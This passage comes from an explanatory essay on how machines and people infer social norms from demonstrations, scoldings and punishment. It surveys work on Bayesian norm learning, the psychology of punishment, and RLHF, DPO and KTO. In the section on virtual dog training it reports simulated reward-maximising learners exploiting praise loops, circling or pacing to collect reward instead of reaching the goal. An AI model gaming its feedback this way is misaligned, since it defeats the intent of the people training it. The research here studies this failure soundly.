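The learner first sees years without any crossings until it guesses "at most zero". If it never guesses this, it fails when the norm is "at most zero". It then sees years with one crossing until it guesses "at most one", then years with two, and so on. If this continues forever, the sequence includes every possible number of crossings, so it is a proper text for "as often as you like". But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it fails on that norm. Any learner that can identify all the limits therefore fails on some sequence when there is no limit.

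Labelled examples of forbidden behaviour remove the difficulty. The learner first guesses "as often as you like" and keeps that guess until it sees a forbidden year. If the smallest forbidden number so far is four, it guesses "at most three". Once it sees a year that exceeds the true limit by one, its guess is correct and stays correct.

The same holds for the automata that represent norms. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that Gold's negative result covers finite automata and temporal logic formulas. With an informant, a learner can list all automata in order of size and always guess the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong automaton listed before the true one disagrees with it about some string, and the learner rules that automaton out when the string's label eventually appears.

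Roy and colleagues try to do without examples of forbidden behavior, because observing a self-driving car's failures could mean watching it hit pedestrians. They limit the size of the automaton and look for one that accepts all the examples and otherwise permits as little as possible. The result closely describes what people did, which may differ from the norm. If the examples are years with zero, one and three crossings, and the automaton is allowed up to five states, it will permit exactly those numbers and forbid crossing twice.

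### When the labels are scoldings

A neighbour is a much weaker source than an informant, because she reacts only to the walks she sees, her silence doesn't always mean approval, and she makes mistakes. If she wrongly scolds the first crossing of one year, the simple learner above lowers its limit to zero and keeps it there, whatever permitted years it sees later. A learner that weighed several reactions could correct this, but only if her mistakes were independent of each other.

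Gold's result also depends on how little his learner assumes. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, an online account of the proof, notes that the learner has no deadline, accuracy target or probability distribution. Constraint inference assumes more, including a model of how people choose, so it can draw conclusions from what people never do.

So the theorem doesn't imply that learning norms requires scoldings. Linguists have had a similar argument about children, who seem to learn grammar with little correction. Johnson (2004) reports that many people see Gold's theorem as the mathematical basis for the claim that some knowledge of language must be innate, although views differ on what it shows.

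### What scolded acts have in common

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an approach that uses sanctions directly to find norms. An agent watches for a violation signal, identifies the situation that triggered it, and learns the norm from that. Stephen Cranefield, Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and others have simulated how agents could identify norms by observation.

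This approach can reveal that the state lacks something. Suppose the learner sees 20 crossings of the garden, and the neighbour scolds nine of them:

| Had the man asked? | Crossings | Scolded |
|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 9 |
| Yes | 10 | 0 |
| All crossings | 20 | 9 |

To a learner that records only tiles, the neighbour seems to scold 45% of crossings unpredictably. A learner that also records earlier events can look for what the scolded crossings have in common. The data are about 37,000 times more probable with separate scolding rates for the two groups of crossings than with a single rate of 45%. Any split improves the fit somewhat, so the learner should require a larger improvement when it has tried many splits, but this one would be large enough even after hundreds of attempts.

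In this case the scoldings provide evidence that extra demonstrations would not. The man crosses the garden whether or not he has asked, so his behaviour doesn't show that asking matters. The neighbour scolds him for the same step on some occasions and not others, which gives the learner a reason to look at what came before it.

Oren and Meneguzzi object that violation signals are of little use when agents mostly comply. Their method instead infers each agent's goal and generates other plans for reaching it. Anything in those plans that no agent ever does becomes a candidate prohibition. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris always avoid London, even though the obvious route goes through it, there may be a rule against changing there. In the basic version, as in constraint inference, a single violation rules out the prohibition, but they also describe an extension that tolerates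 violations.

### Learning rules from people who obey them

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give the learner a list of 68 possible norms and have it calculate the probability of each. The learner assumes that everybody else knows the norms and plans to follow them while pursuing their own interests. For each norm, it works out how valuable each action would be to an agent that wanted to comply, then uses the noisily rational formula to calculate how likely the agent is to take that action. Actions that comply with a norm are more likely if the norm is real, so when the learner observes them, it uses Bayes' theorem to raise the norm's probability.

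The test took place in a simulated world with apple trees, private territories and a river that needs cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that train neural networks by trial and error had needed millions. But it started with a large advantage, because it could plan with a model of the world and its list of candidate norms included the true ones.

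The learner also accepted many norms that didn't exist. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When there was only one real norm, just 6% of the accepted norms were real. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. Others came from states that never occurred for practical reasons. For example, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so the learner inferred a norm against moving when the river was very dirty.

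The learner made the opposite mistake with a norm that farmers should pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Sanctions would probably have helped here. If cleaners had complained when they weren't paid, the learner could have distinguished an obligation that is hard to meet from one that doesn't exist.

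The experiments didn't include sanctions, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explain how to add them. They distinguish learning what the norm is from wanting to comply, and a sanction contributes to both. In a simplified version of their formula with one norm, the agent's reward is

r′ = r − P(norm) × C × v

where C is how much the agent minds breaking the norm and v is 1 if it breaks it and 0 otherwise. If C is 2 and a scolding raises the probability of the norm from 50% to 90%, the expected cost of trespassing rises from 1 to 1.8. That is the scolding as evidence. An agent that doesn't care about norms has a C of 0, so this change makes no difference to it. It may still keep off the grass if it dislikes being scolded and expects that to happen again, which is the scolding as a motive. Keeping these apart lets a designer build a robot that learns from a scolding without having to fear one.

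People seem to infer norms from both what others do and how onlookers respond. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes a study that asked 200 Americans about a scenario in which a diner leaves a tray on the table. Participants thought it less likely that a norm required people to return trays after the diner left the tray, but more likely again if an onlooker asked the diner to take it back. A model in which a shared norm influences both the diner and the onlooker predicted their judgements well.

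Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, use a much more cautious rule. If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it treats them all as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary.

In a simulated supermarket, the learner had to reach the shopping baskets. From 1,000 demonstrations, it found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 places where it had to make a decision. It completed the task almost every time from the start of practice and broke no norms, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to perform well. Maximum entropy IRL recovered much the same reward for reaching the baskets, but took about 50 hours.

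Most of these obligations aren't norms in the ordinary sense. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one, and that a "forbidden" one may only be inefficient. After a single demonstration of the walk along the path, their learner would treat every step as obligatory. If the robot slipped onto a tile where nobody had been, it would have no permitted action, so they limit the method to deterministic environments.

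The approach still relied on punishment. The expert that gave the demonstrations had learned to behave by losing 50 points in training for every norm it broke, and the learner benefited from those penalties without receiving any.

A second algorithm looks for changes that different demonstrations share. It inferred from two complete shopping trips that shoppers must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave the shop. A rule that the agent must pay before it leaves would stop the learner that steals the trinket when there is no guard, because the rule doesn't mention guards. But if both shoppers happened to stop for coffee, the algorithm would infer that shoppers must do that too.

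### Numbers for the rules, and rules for the numbers

The case against reward functions is strongest when the state is fixed. If an automaton tracks the history, a reward function can work. Scheutz and Little themselves recommend reward machines, which are automata that switch between reward functions as events occur. Reward machines can represent any norm whose relevant history an automaton can track, and a program can learn these machines from data. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula is also a reward function, defined over histories.

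Explicit rules need numerical weights when they conflict. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* starts with a list of norms and infers the weight the demonstrator gives each one from behaviour. Each trajectory is scored by the weighted sum of its violation costs, and the learner compares the demonstrator's choices with those of a noisily rational agent that tries to keep this sum low. Apart from the enlarged state, this is IRL with violation costs as the features.

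Suppose a robot carrying medicine gives a weight of 0.3 to staying off the garden and 0.7 to being at the patient's door, and each time step spent violating a norm adds that norm's weight to a penalty. A shortcut across two garden tiles adds 0.6 but gets the robot there one step sooner, which saves 0.7, so the robot takes it. If the shortcut crossed three tiles, it would add 0.9, and the robot would keep to the path. Without weights, the robot would have no way to decide between the two rules. The measure is still crude because it only counts time steps, so a step that crushes a rare orchid counts the same as one on bare lawn. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that the badness of breaking a real moral norm probably doesn't depend mainly on how long the violation lasts.

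Designers can also combine the two approaches. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) have a designer write the main objectives of a task in temporal logic and use them to judge both the demonstrations and the learner's attempts. The learner infers a reward that fits these objectives. They report that this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations that simulated robot arms needed to learn a task.

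Other people can argue with a written rule, which they can't do with a reward that merely has memory. If a robot has learned "stay off the garden until you have asked", it can show the neighbour that rule, and she can reply that asking last spring doesn't count for this year. If the robot had only a table of weights, she would have to wait for it to make that mistake and then scold it again.

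## What people mean when they punish, and what observers learn

Every method for learning from punishment makes an assumption about why people punish. If the neighbour scolds the man to make trespassing unpleasant, her scolding is an incentive, and a learner can treat it as a negative reward. If she scolds him to tell him he shouldn't be there, it is a message that the learner has to interpret, and the learner can find out as much about her from it as about the garden. Psychologists have studied these questions by having people train simulated learners, and by asking people what they conclude when an authority punishes somebody.

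### Training a dog to keep off the flowers

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had people train virtual dogs to go home along the path on a three-by-three grid laid out like the walker's.

They compared two ways in which a learner could use praise and punishment. A reward-maximising learner treats each reaction as a reward and looks for the behaviour that collects the most in the long run. A learner that reads feedback as a message assumes that the trainer has a particular policy π in mind, and works out which policy best explains the reactions:

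P(π | reactions) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here f₁ is the reaction to action a₁ in state s₁, and so on. Praise is likely if the action matches the policy π, and punishment is likely if it doesn't. The learner considers 2,592 policies on this grid, one for each way of choosing an action on the eight tiles other than the house. It then takes the action most likely to be right.

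Suppose a trainer gives a dog 1 point for every correct step and takes away 1 for every wrong one. The dog goes up twice and right once along the path, earning 3 points. It then goes down through two garden tiles, losing 2, and steps left onto the path again, earning 1 because leaving the garden is correct. It is back where it started with 2 extra points and can go round again. Walking home earns only 4 points and ends the game, so a patient reward-maximiser will circle for ever. A learner that reads feedback as a message has no reason to circle, because it takes praise for going up from the first tile to mean only that up is the right way to go from there.

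A trainer who uses feedback as an incentive could prevent this by rewarding the dog only when it reaches the house or by punishing detours more heavily. Ho and colleagues therefore reasoned that such trainers should avoid creating these loops, or at least remove them once a dog starts to exploit them.

In the first experiment, 39 people reacted to every possible move, each made by a different dog. Their options ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. They also judged whether a dog would prefer mixtures of praise and punishment to nothing. Together, the reactions and judgements indicated that 36 of the 39 people gave feedback containing at least one loop that a dog would gain from. The six-step loop described above earned 1.20 points on average, with a shock counting as −1 and treats as 1.

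Whether the feedback was physical or verbal made little difference. In a second version, 36 of the 40 people who could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits produced a loop, as did 35 of another 40 who could use only scolding and praise.

### When the dog exploits the praise

People might give generous praise at first and withdraw it once the dog has learned. Ho and colleagues tested this with scripted dogs that improved regardless of what the trainer did. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two days of perfect behaviour, 37 trainers gave it an average total of 0.67 points. In a longer version with 41 trainers and seven perfect days, the average total was 0.19, which was not significantly above zero. Trainers had reduced their praise for correct steps along the path, but still gave about 0.4 points per step. MacGlashan and colleagues' theory that people compare an action with the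 learner's habits predicts a decline like this, but it also predicts that praise will disappear once the correct step is a habit, which didn't happen.

Another 540 people trained learners that responded to their feedback, some by maximising reward and others by reading the feedback as a message. In two of the three versions the learner was a dog, and in the third it was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud on a white carpet. Nearly all the learners learned to stay on the path. Those that read feedback as a message usually went on to the goal, while those that maximised reward often walked up and down the path collecting praise.

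The trainers didn't reduce their praise for learners that exploited it. In one version, they slightly increased it for the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at finding loops. A simulated trainer that punished wrong turns and gave a large reward only at the house succeeded with every kind of learner, so the task was possible.

These results are good evidence against adding people's feedback to a learner's reward and training the learner to maximise the total, but not against every method that trains behaviour directly. A TAMER agent considers only the immediate reaction to each step, so it has no reason to cross the garden to earn praise later. Policy shaping treats feedback as evidence of which action is right, and Ho and colleagues cite it in support of their approach.

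The loops also depend on praise. If the neighbour only scolds, every reaction is zero or negative, so the robot can't gain by going round in circles. The experiments are therefore less informative about scolding alone, which is all the man in the garden receives.

It is also harder to tell what the trainers intended. They may have meant their feedback as an incentive but designed it badly, since few people work out how much reward a dog could collect on a six-step detour. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 39 trainers gave feedback that clearly marked correct and incorrect steps. Another 16 praised steps onto the path even when the dog was heading away from the house, and punished steps onto the garden. They seem to have been marking where dogs are allowed to go, which is closer to a rule such as "stay off the garden" than to a label on the best next move. Their feedback gives some support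 to the view that people have explicit rules in mind when they punish. A learner that took their praise to mean "this is the best step" would misread it.

It is unclear how far these results apply outside the game. The trainers lost nothing by giving shocks and treats, and the learners had no wishes of their own. Ho and colleagues leave open whether real dogs and children treat feedback as a message, and whether parents create loops that their children learn to exploit.

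### Punishments that do no harm

*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people see punishment as more than an incentive. A harmless punishment would be useless as an incentive, but people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to be as effective as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred them. They also expected the target to learn more when the message was easier to work out. On this account, a neighbour who silently puts up a small fence where the man crossed could teach him as much as one who shouts. These findings describe what people expect punishment to do, rather than its actual effects.

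*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* reports two experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Players punished uncooperative partners less when they could tell those partners how they felt. Expressing their feelings privately did not have this effect, so the punishment was probably not just a way of venting. At least some of it seems to have been a message that players could send in another way.

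Once the target has understood the message, however, it may stop working. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students play 40 rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 lab dollars and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If the other three contribute everything, a player who also does so ends the round with

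0.4 × 80 = 32

while a player who contributes nothing ends it with

20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44

In some groups, players could pay to punish each other, and every dollar spent took away 10% of the target's earnings. If the other three each spend a dollar on the player with 44, that player is left with about 31, so keeping the money no longer pays. In other groups, players could only send disapproval points, which didn't change anyone's earnings.

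Contributions rose throughout the 40 rounds when players could take money from each other. With disapproval points alone, they rose for about seven rounds and then declined until they were no higher than in groups that had no way to react. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only 56 groups, and contributions in the groups without any reactions unexpectedly recovered halfway through before falling again. The disapproval also came from anonymous players who had no other way to react, whereas a neighbour who disapproves can also stop lending out her ladder.

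The students knew after a few rounds what the others wanted, so further disapproval taught them little, and they still earned more by keeping the money. In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues give a contrasting example, in which a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, nobody praises him for them, but he keeps writing that way because he has come to find it satisfying. A learner that only wanted praise would eventually stop. Ho and colleagues conclude that feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action.

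Punishment can therefore be both a message and an incentive, and which matters more depends on what the target wants. Allen wanted to write well and only needed to know how. The students, like the man taking a short cut, already knew what others wanted but stood to gain by ignoring it. A robot built to serve other people's wishes is like Allen, unless its designers have also given it a strong reason to save time.

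In their work with the dogs, Ho and colleagues also accept that what a reward or punishment communicates depends partly on its value as an incentive. If the signals were arbitrary, trainers could just as easily use shocks for correct steps and biscuits for mistakes.

### Judging the act and the punisher together

An onlooker who recognises a scolding as a message still has to decide what caused it. The person being scolded may have done something wrong, or the scolder may dislike them. Some theories of punishment focus on what it reveals about the act, and others on what it does for the punisher's reputation. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) proposes that people make both inferences at once through inverse planning, which means working out which beliefs and motives would have led someone to choose the observed action.

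In their model, observers imagine an authority choosing between responses to an act, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. Leaving out some constants, the value of each response to the authority is

U = b·(effect on the target) + j·(proportion to the wrong) + s·(gain or loss to the authority)

Any punishment harms the target. The weight b measures bias, and is negative if the authority wants to hurt the target and positive if it wants to protect them. The weight j measures how much the authority cares about justice. The term j multiplies is highest when the harm is proportionate to the wrongness of the act, and falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh. The weight s measures selfishness.

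The authority then chooses noisily rationally, with probability proportional to exp(β·U). Observers who don't know the three weights or the wrongness w of the act infer them all together:

P(w, b, j, s | response) ∝ P(response | w, b, j, s) × P(w, b, j, s)

If the neighbour shouts at the man for a long time, for example, an observer who is sure she is fair will conclude that he did something serious, while one who is sure the garden is worthless will conclude that she has something against him.

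Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 1,254 adults in the United States. They invented societies and actions so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. In one story, an authority catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of his "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority, both before and after learning what the authority did.

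The first experiment, with 358 people, varied what the stories revealed beforehand. When a story described the authority as caring about justice but left the act unexplained, participants rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. When the authority was not particularly concerned with justice, the difference was only about 0.7 points. Radkani and colleagues say punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case, although by these figures it still had roughly half the effect.

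The effect on the authority's reputation depended on the act. If participants already believed the act was wrong, they rated an authority that punished it about 2.2 points higher on caring about justice than one that did nothing. If they believed the act was harmless, they rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points lower.

The second experiment, with 535 people, varied the relationship between the authority and the target. Participants learned more about the act when the authority did something unexpected, such as punishing an ally or not punishing a competitor. This effect was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice (p = 0.003) and borderline when they believed the authority was just (p = 0.057).

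The third experiment, with 361 people, varied whether punishing harmed or benefited the authority. The more the authority's choice went against its interests, the less selfish and more just it seemed. Similarly, in the earlier garden calculation, a scolding is better evidence that the garden matters when giving it is worse for the neighbour. The experiment didn't test this directly, because participants already knew from the stories whether the act was wrong.

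Radkani and colleagues set the model's constants using only the first experiment, then predicted how average beliefs would change in the other two. They compared it with formulas that predict each belief separately, either from the harm to the target alone or from that harm together with the authority's gain or loss. The figures below are correlations between predicted and actual changes in belief, so 1 would be a perfect match:

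| Belief | Inverse planning | Harm to the target | Harm to the target and gain or loss to the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the act was | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| How much the authority cares about justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| How biased it is | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| How selfish it is | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

Inverse planning did best on all four, although it missed some effects. For instance, participants thought that unjust authorities were more selfish even when selfishness didn't explain their actions. The alternative formulas were also simple and ignored people's prior beliefs. In the first experiment, inverse planning still did better after Radkani and colleagues added those beliefs to the alternatives.

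This is the best evidence that people treat punishing as a choice that reveals the punisher's motives. It also supports the view that sanctions reveal norms if observers trust the punisher. It counts against treating all punished behaviour alike, because the same punishment for the same act was stronger evidence when it came from a just authority.

The stories made the observers' task easier than it would be in real life, because each one named a single act and nobody had to work out which part of Tudo's behaviour the authority objected to. Every participant also saw all three responses to the same act, which may have encouraged them to compare them. Radkani and colleagues point out that they measured reported beliefs about imaginary societies, which may not match how people behave. They also note that children, or adults elsewhere, may reason differently.

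### A neighbour who may be hostile

Their idea can be added to the garden example in a simple form. In the earlier calculation, the neighbour scolded 90% of the time if there was a garden penalty and 10% of the time if there wasn't, and one scolding raised the probability of a penalty from 50% to 90%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that she is hostile to the man and scolds him nine times in ten whatever the truth about the garden. If there is no penalty, the probability that she scolds him is

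0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

It is still 0.9 if there is a penalty, so one scolding raises the probability of a penalty to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%

The probability that she is hostile also rises to 64%, because the learner can't separate the two explanations:

| | Garden penalty | No garden penalty |
|---|---|---|
| She is fair | 32% | 4% |
| She is hostile | 32% | 32% |

Further scoldings make it even less likely that she is a fair neighbour who doesn't mind about the garden, but they fit the other three possibilities equally well. The probability of a penalty never rises above two thirds, however often she scolds the man.

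Her silence is more informative. If she sees the man on the grass and says nothing, the probability of a penalty falls to 17%, since a hostile neighbour would probably have scolded him. This matches the finding that people learned more when an authority chose not to punish a competitor. If there is instead a 50% chance that she is too fond of the man to scold him more than one time in ten, her scolding is more informative, and it raises the probability of a penalty to 83%.

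The learner can become more confident by watching how she treats the same man elsewhere. If she scolds him on the grass but says nothing when he uses the path, the probability of a penalty rises from 64% to 83%, because a hostile neighbour would usually have scolded him there too. If instead a second neighbour, equally likely to be hostile, also scolds him on the grass, the probability rises from 64% to 76%, and to 85% if a third does too. This works only if the neighbours don't all dislike him because of the same quarrel.

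### The same scoldings, different conclusions

People who start with different beliefs may not come to agree even if they see the same punishments and reason correctly. Suppose two residents both think there is a 50% chance that the neighbour is hostile. One is 90% sure that the garden matters, and the other is 90% sure that it doesn't. They then watch her scold the man four times:

| | Garden matters, before | Garden matters, after | She is hostile, before | She is hostile, after |
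|---|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 90% | 95% | 50% | 53% |
| Second resident | 10% | 18% | 50% | 91% |

They still disagree about the garden, and now they also disagree about her, because the second resident finds it easier to believe that she is hostile than that the garden matters.

Radkani and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate experiment, in which people read about an authority that harshly punished four people for daxing. Beforehand, 57 participants had learned that daxing was wrong, and another 56 had learned that it was harmless. After the four punishments, the two groups' average ratings of the act were still 2 points apart on the seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much the authority cared about justice also differed by about 1.7 points, although the stories had given neither group any information about that.

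A third group of 52 didn't know whether daxing was wrong but believed the authority was just. After the same four punishments, they largely agreed with the first group about both the act and the authority. Punishment can therefore spread a norm among people who trust the punisher and haven't made up their minds. It is much less effective with people who are already sure the act is harmless.

A learner that starts with strong beliefs faces the same danger. One designed to be nearly certain that gardens don't matter may explain away every scolding as hostility, while one designed to be certain that people are always fair will accept every prejudice as a norm. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either starting belief, so the learner needs other evidence about the punishers, such as how they treat people they have no quarrel with.

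### Punishing in front of an audience

People who punish often know that others are watching and will judge them for it. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* describes a model in which the punisher works out what observers would infer from each possible response, and weighs this against other goals before choosing. The paper uses the model to explain patterns found in earlier studies of punishment.

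*A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the model to authorities with polarised audiences. It distinguishes an authority that wants to change people's beliefs about what is wrong from one that wants people to think well of it. These aims can conflict, since a punishment that teaches the norm to one group may make the authority look biased to another. The results come from simulations and are meant as predictions for future experiments.

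An audience can weaken the evidence from both scolding and silence. If the neighbour whom the learner knows to be fair holds back half her scoldings for fear of looking petty, her silence is only as informative as that of a neighbour who is at her window half the time. If she instead wants to look public-spirited, the audience might raise her chance of scolding when she doesn't mind about the garden from 10% to 50%. One scolding would then raise the probability of a penalty to only 64%, the same figure as for the neighbour who may be hostile. A learner should therefore record who else was present, which the earlier calculations all left out.

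Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2026) studied how people behave when they expect biased punishment in *Divided We Act*. In an experiment with 2,400 people, participants divided money between recipients with opposing politics, sometimes privately and sometimes in public, where partisan observers could punish them. The more polarised the observers were, the less equal the public divisions became, because participants expected, correctly, that even fair divisions would be punished. Because real money was involved, this is better evidence about behaviour than ratings of imaginary authorities, although political opponents may be more hostile than most neighbours.

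The garden example shows why biased punishment is a poor incentive as well as a poor message. If the neighbour is fair and cares about the garden, keeping to the path lowers the man's chance of a scolding from 90% to 10%. If there is a 50% chance that she is hostile, keeping to the path lowers it only from 90% to 50%, so he has half as much reason to stay out of the garden. If she is certainly hostile, she will scold him equally often in both places, so her scoldings give him no reason to avoid the garden and give a learner no evidence that it matters.

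## Whether training language models on human judgements removes the limit

A neighbour's scolding can reflect her temper, her quarrels and who is watching her. Companies that train language models collect human judgements more systematically, by asking people to rate answers. A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It learns first from a huge amount of text, then usually from examples of good answers, and finally from people's ratings of its own answers. This last stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) names GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that have benefited from it.

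If a low rating is a kind of scolding, language models trained on human judgements already learn from negative feedback, and the limit of standard IRL may no longer matter in practice.

### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, a rater sees a prompt x and two answers, and picks one. Call the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected one y₂. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, explain, the usual assumption is that

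P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which turns any difference into a probability. This is the formula that ranking methods use for trajectories, or reward-rational choice with two options. A second neural network, the reward model, learns an r that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then trains to maximise

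average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it was before this stage. The second term penalises it for moving away from its starting point, because a model that pursued the reward alone might stop writing grammatical text. The best policy for this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This is noisily rational choice again, except that each answer also counts in proportion to how likely it was at the start.

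Only differences in reward matter in these formulas. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what to do about a neighbour who keeps scolding him. One answer tells him to shout back and the other tells him to pull up her flowers. A rater, who can say which answer is worse but not that both are bad, prefers the shouting. Rewards of −1 and −3 predict this choice with a probability of 0.88, and so do rewards of 9 and 7. If the model gave these two answers equally often at the start and never gave any others, then after training with β = 1 it would advise him to shout 88% of the time.

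Comparing more answers helps, since people would prefer "apologise and use the path" to shouting. But no number of comparisons shows which answers are acceptable, because even the most preferred answer may be unacceptable. A neighbour who scolds someone for one walk and watches another without objecting gives some evidence of which walks are acceptable.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs, by minimising

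−log σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If both start at a probability of 10%, and the preferred answer falls to 5% while the rejected one falls to 1%, the expression inside the logarithm rises from 0.5 to 0.83 (with β = 1), so the loss falls. The 14 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that nobody compared.

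### Learning from a bare "bad"

A thumbs-down on a single answer is closer to a scolding, since it doesn't name a rival. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) for such labels. They named it after two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes out the values that KTO assigns to labelled answers:

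good answer: λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

bad answer: λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

In these formulas, r is log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count. Training raises the average value, so it makes good answers more likely and bad answers less likely.

The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers. Labelling an answer "bad" in KTO therefore still means comparing it, but with the model's usual answers instead of a single rival answer. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly proposed that trainers judge a dog's behaviour against its habits.

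In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and could do so with up to 90% fewer good examples. To compare the two methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair of answers into a good one and a bad one, so "bad" meant only that the answer was the less preferred of the two. They report that KTO's success doesn't depend on labels made from pairs. An even simpler method, which assigned +1 to preferred answers and −1 to rejected ones, did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. These results suggest that a language model can learn much from crude labels, although the data still included good answers.

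### Why the push has to fade

Training on bad answers alone can go wrong, because there may be no point at which the model has moved far enough away from them. A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula. An obvious way to discourage a bad word is to make the logarithm of its probability p as low as possible. Each update then lowers the word's score in proportion to 1 − p. Minimising p itself lowers the score in proportion to p(1 − p):

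| Probability of the bad word | Its logarithm | Push when minimising the logarithm | Push when minimising the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.01% | −9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The logarithm has no lowest value, so the first method never stops pushing the word's probability down, and it pushes hardest when that probability is almost zero. The same network weights produce every other word, so continuing to change them to suppress a word the model no longer uses can damage the rest of its writing. Hoang and colleagues' limit on the weight of bad demonstrations guards against a related problem.

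KTO's push on a bad answer also weakens as the answer's probability moves far from its starting value. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, the push is 38 times weaker than at the start once the answer has become about 150 times less likely. It is equally weak if the answer has become 150 times more likely, so one complaint hardly affects an answer that the rest of the training strongly favours. This is sensible if the complaint is a mistake, but not if it is the only report of a serious harm.

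*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used the version whose push fades. The researchers trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. A program scored each answer +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The researchers then had some models learn only from their correct answers and others only from their wrong ones.

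They measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. Training only on wrong answers raised this share for nearly every k, and often matched standard methods that use both correct and wrong answers. On one set of test problems, a model trained this way solved 94.0% at the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts, against 93.9% and 98.2% for a standard method. A model trained only on correct answers improved at the first attempt, but beyond eight attempts it did worse than before training, because its answers had become too alike.

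Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to where the lost probability goes. When training lowers the score of a wrong word, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to a wrong answer, 40% to the right answer and 10% to another wrong answer. One update of size 1 against the first wrong answer raises the right answer to about 50% and the other wrong answer to only 11%. If the right answer had started at 10% and the other wrong answer at 40%, most of the gain would have gone to the other wrong answer.

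Negative feedback works well here because the model already had a good idea of the right answer. Zhu and colleagues say that it refines existing knowledge rather than teaching new behaviour. The labels were also always correct, and they marked failures at a task, such as wrong sums, rather than anyone's disapproval. By contrast, a walker who doesn't know what the neighbour would accept could respond to a scolding by finding another way across her flowers.

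### Whether the limit has gone

There is a straightforward argument that RLHF removes the limit. It supplies both things that standard IRL lacked: the rater's choice is the reaction, and the formula with σ is the factor that links reactions to the reward. The reward it infers also describes the wishes of the rater, not those of whoever produced the answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the training of language models as a form of IRL. If RLHF is a form of IRL, then one form of IRL no longer has the limit.

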